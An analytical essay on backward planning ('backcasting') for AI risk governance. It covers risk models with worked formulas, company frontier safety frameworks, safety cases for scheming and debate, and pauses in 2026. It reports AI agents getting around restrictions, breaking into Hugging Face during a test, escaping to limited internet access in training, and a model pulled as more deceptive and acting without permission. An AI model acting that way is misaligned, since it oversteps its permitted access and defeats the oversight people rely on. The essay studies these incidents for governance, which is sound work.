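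Hardly any AI research calls its method backcasting. The clearest exception is a workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The organisers combined backcasting with lessons from history (RAND, 2025), and RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* presents the workshop as a pilot. The workshop started from a hopeful future for society rather than a level of risk. Researchers in risk management come closer to Jablonowski's idea, although they don't use the term backcasting.

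### From a tolerable risk to the safeguards on a model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out one possible process. Society decides how much risk it will tolerate. Developers model the routes from a hazard to harm and estimate how likely and severe each one is. Independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with the tolerable risk before allowing a company to deploy the system.

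Planners can also run such a model backwards. In an invented example, a government will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals use an AI model to black out a large city. Suppose $n$ criminal groups try each year, a share $q$ of them get past the model's safeguards, and each group that does has a chance $s$ of succeeding. If $R$ is the tolerable risk, the company has to ensure that

$$n\,q\,s \le R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{R}{n\,s}.$$

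If 20 groups each have a 1 in 500 chance of success, the safeguards may let through at most 2.5 per cent of them. If the company can only keep that share down to 10 per cent, it must not offer a model that gives a group more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The company can therefore stay within the same tolerable risk by tightening its safeguards or by limiting what the model can do.

It also determines how much evidence the company needs. By the rule of three, about 120 independent attempts without a breach would support a figure of 2.5 per cent, provided the testers are as skilled as real criminals. If five companies offer similar models and criminals can try them all, each company may let through only 0.5 per cent. Supporting that figure takes about 600 attempts without a breach.

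Published work on AI covers only parts of this chain. Touzet and colleagues find that most risk estimates only measure what models can do. A test of hacking skill helps to estimate $s$, but it doesn't measure how many criminals will try or how many will get past the safeguards. Researchers also tend to overlook how events are connected. If one group publishes a way around the safeguards, all 20 may get through, which would raise the yearly chance of a blackout to about 1 in 25.

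### Company frameworks and the EU code

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and describes their purpose as keeping risks at an acceptable level. That is a risk goal, though a vague one. The rules companies actually follow mostly begin with capabilities instead.

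OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. Under it, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm is rated "High", and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model that could create unprecedented routes to harm is rated "Critical" and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI wants the law to work in a similar way. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for mandatory "capability-based" regulation.

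Capability thresholds are useful because a company can test for them now, whereas it can't wait to count catastrophes. But the same capability can carry very different risks depending on the safeguards. In the blackout example, a model that gives criminals a 1 in 500 chance of success creates a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with good safeguards and 1 in 25 with none. OpenAI relies on the word "sufficiently" to specify where in that range the risk must fall, but does not attach a number to it.

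Thresholds also direct attention to what people already know how to measure. OpenAI made measurability an explicit condition for tracking a risk. It listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, for which it was still developing tests. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got around their restrictions, seem at least as close to these research categories as to the ones OpenAI tracked.

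Some thresholds are too vague to plan from. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that Anthropic had not yet defined the capabilities for its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. Another developer, xAI, had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. For a possible US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task, she proposes requiring staff to report dangerous capabilities well before the point at which development must stop.

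Planners can calculate how much earlier. If a capability doubles every $D$ months, a safeguard takes $\ell$ months to prepare and development must stop at level $C^*$, staff have to report at

$$C_{\text{report}} = C^* \times 2^{-\ell/D}.$$

In an invented example, if a safeguard takes a year and a capability doubles every six months, the reporting level is a quarter of the stopping level. If the capability doubles every three months, the reporting level is a sixteenth of the stopping level. The speed of improvement does change. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company kept the same reporting level through such a change, it would have half as long to prepare.

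The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a risk goal. Companies that sign its safety chapter must identify the systemic risks of their most advanced models, estimate how likely and severe the harm could be, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also estimate when they will reach the next risk tier, a date that backward planners need. But the companies define these tiers largely by capabilities and write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

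A company can therefore fit the code around its existing system. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

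### Drafting a safety case for a future system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument that developers can make about an AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

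Writing a safety case for a system that doesn't exist yet is a form of backward planning. The writers start with the conclusion they want to defend, list the claims that would support it and ask what evidence each claim needs. Any missing evidence becomes a research task. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) did this for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They concluded that nobody could yet confidently support many of the assumptions their arguments needed.

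Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, drafted a case of this kind in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. People may no longer be able to check such work themselves. The company therefore trains the agent through debates in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers and a judge decides who is right. The argument needs four claims, and each leaves work to do:

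| Claim | What researchers would still need |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debating | A way to tell whether it held back during training |
| Good debaters are mostly honest | Evidence that nobody can win with a false argument too complicated to refute |
| The agent stays honest while it works | Training that keeps up as its tasks change |
| The company can tolerate some errors | A way to recognise tasks in which one false result could be disastrous |

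The last claim matters because training is unlikely to make an agent perfectly honest. An agent that reports 99.9 per cent of 10,000 experiments honestly still falsifies about ten. That may be harmless if colleagues repeat the important experiments, but not if developers rely on one of those ten to decide whether the next model is safe to release.

A list like this is most useful with dates. If the research behind the second claim takes five years and companies will have such agents in two, planners know now that they need a different argument or a later launch. Part of the sketch is already out of date. According to WPXI, METR believes that AI assistance explains much of Anthropic's faster development. OpenAI still doesn't fully rely on alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm during research. It relies heavily on isolating its models,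 according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A safety case can also be too narrow. Touzet and colleagues warn that it doesn't replace a risk model, because its writers don't set out to cover every route to harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on experience in other safety-critical industries. It describes earlier work on AI safety cases as a valuable way of thinking about deployment, but calls for attention to a system's whole life.

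OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

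The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness at which they will stop work. The guidelines don't cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

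These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI would still have to state what risk it accepts and show that the precautions reduce risk to that level. It does at least require some form of safety case. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that researchers must link every job involving AI agents to an approved safety case. A central system can stop further output from a job within 35 seconds.

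### Were the pauses of 2026 planned?

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it revised that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition weakens the commitment most in a close race, when companies are under the greatest pressure to take risks, though Anthropic could argue that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful one takes over. The European water planners made a similar change when they qualified their goal of sustainable water with "as far as possible".

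OpenAI made the next pauses, after failures. In July, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI stopped internal access, built new tests, then restored limited use. The same month, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

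In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said it did so because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two triggers: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

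The response to Astra was partly planned, since OpenAI had decided in 2025 that Critical models need safeguards during development. But the preparation came late, and many Astra jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure environments. Planners who had worked back from the Critical threshold would have started building those environments earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then also rewriting its safety rules.

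The September halt was a reaction. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in training exploited an error in the network settings and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to 20 September and puts the halt at 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, but the later date fits better with the restart on 1 October. OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

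When OpenAI resumed training, it barred frontier models in training from the live internet. Three weeks later, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In November, OpenAI described a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. This resembles the last link of the chain, which requires evidence before the next stage, but OpenAI's own safety bodies judge whether the evidence is good enough.

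Outsiders are gaining a larger role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR and three other evaluators will get deep access to OpenAI's models and systems, and that public reports will follow. California sued the company the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The evaluators can find problems OpenAI has missed, but without a stated risk limit they have no agreed standard for judging whether the remaining risk is too high.

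Anthropic's latest delay had a different cause. On 30 November it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei denied that any incident or credible concern had prompted the delay. The company had raised the standard it must meet before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

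This delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer holding back before something went wrong, and it is close to what Jablonowski means by preaction. But it isn't a backcast from a risk goal, because Anthropic did not announce what level of risk the work should achieve. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition therefore seems to have influenced the length of the delay, perhaps as much as the time needed for the safety work did.

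Amodei also wants laws to block training or deployment beyond certain capabilities unless safety improves to match. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes his proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. Critics question whether stricter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards.

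### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th piece of a text before seeing it, the perplexity over $N$ pieces is

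$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions, but the figure also depends on how a laboratory divides up the text. If each word is made of two pieces, the same model has a perplexity of 64 per word. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

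In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki had already called for shared measures of progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He also wanted developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. Such an agreement would give researchers specific milestones to work towards.

OpenAI's proposal looks the most like backcasting of all the company plans. It starts from a future in which people remain in control and works back to what developers must show along the way. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, which resembles Jablonowski's advice to wait until people find a safe way to proceed. But the proposal doesn't give a date, a tolerable chance of losing control, or values for the thresholds, and it doesn't specify who would enforce them.

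### The dispute over numerical targets

A number would make these commitments easier to check. When a company claims to have "sufficiently" reduced a risk, outsiders can hardly prove it wrong. If it claimed a yearly risk below 1 in 1,000, they could ask how many attackers it had assumed and how often its safeguards had failed in tests. Numbers would also let a government add up the risks from several companies.

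Nobody knows the inputs well. In the blackout example, the number of criminal groups might be anywhere from 2 to 200. For the same tolerable risk, the safeguards could let through 25 per cent of the groups if there were 2, but only 0.25 per cent if there were 200. A company that wanted to release its model could choose a number in that range that favoured release, and the result would look like a measurement.

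SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, is an imperfect precedent for opponents of such estimates in frontier AI. As Touzet and colleagues explain, its certifiers accept only verifiable evidence, such as measurements of a hull's strength, so they reject probability estimates. But the Navy does use probabilities selectively for new technologies, for example to study fires in lithium-ion batteries. Frontier AI is also a new technology, and it has no equivalent of a tested hull.

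Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to combine estimates with firm guarantees, as all five industries they reviewed do in some way. They argue that the probability of the most severe outcomes must be zero. But they concede that current AI offers no such guarantees, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, models can find ways around rules, and some catastrophes can't be tested directly. So they call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Even a proof would not bring the probability to zero, because its assumptions could be wrong.

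Regulators can still set requirements that inspectors can check with a yes-or-no answer, such as keeping a training cluster disconnected from the internet. The September incident shows that such a barrier can fail, but the failure also gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop, which a small change in an estimated probability might not have done. Risk estimates seem most useful alongside such requirements, published as ranges with their assumptions, and a favourable estimate should not excuse a failed inspection.

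### The model and its surroundings

A limit for the model alone could be wrong even if everyone agreed on the number. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on the field of system safety to argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the software around a model, the people who use it and the organisation they work for. A reliable model can therefore still be part of a dangerous system. Dobbe even calls safe general-purpose AI a contradiction in terms.

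Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest doses, 1 suggestion in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and nurses catch 95 per cent of these errors. Patients then receive a dangerous dose in 1 case in 20,000. After a year of good suggestions, the nurses check less carefully and catch only half of the errors. The rate rises to 1 in 2,000, but a developer testing only the model would see no difference because the model hasn't changed.

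OpenAI's staged reviews partly reflect this view because they assess what a model can access as well as what it can do, but they can't cover every hospital. Limits on models are still necessary, since a developer can't foresee every use and some dangers arise during training, before outsiders use the model. However, a goal for the whole system gives planners more options. In the blackout example, engineers could make the power grid harder to attack. If that halved the criminals' chance of success, it would reduce the risk as much as halving the share who get past the safeguards. It would also protect the city against models from companies that ignore the limit.
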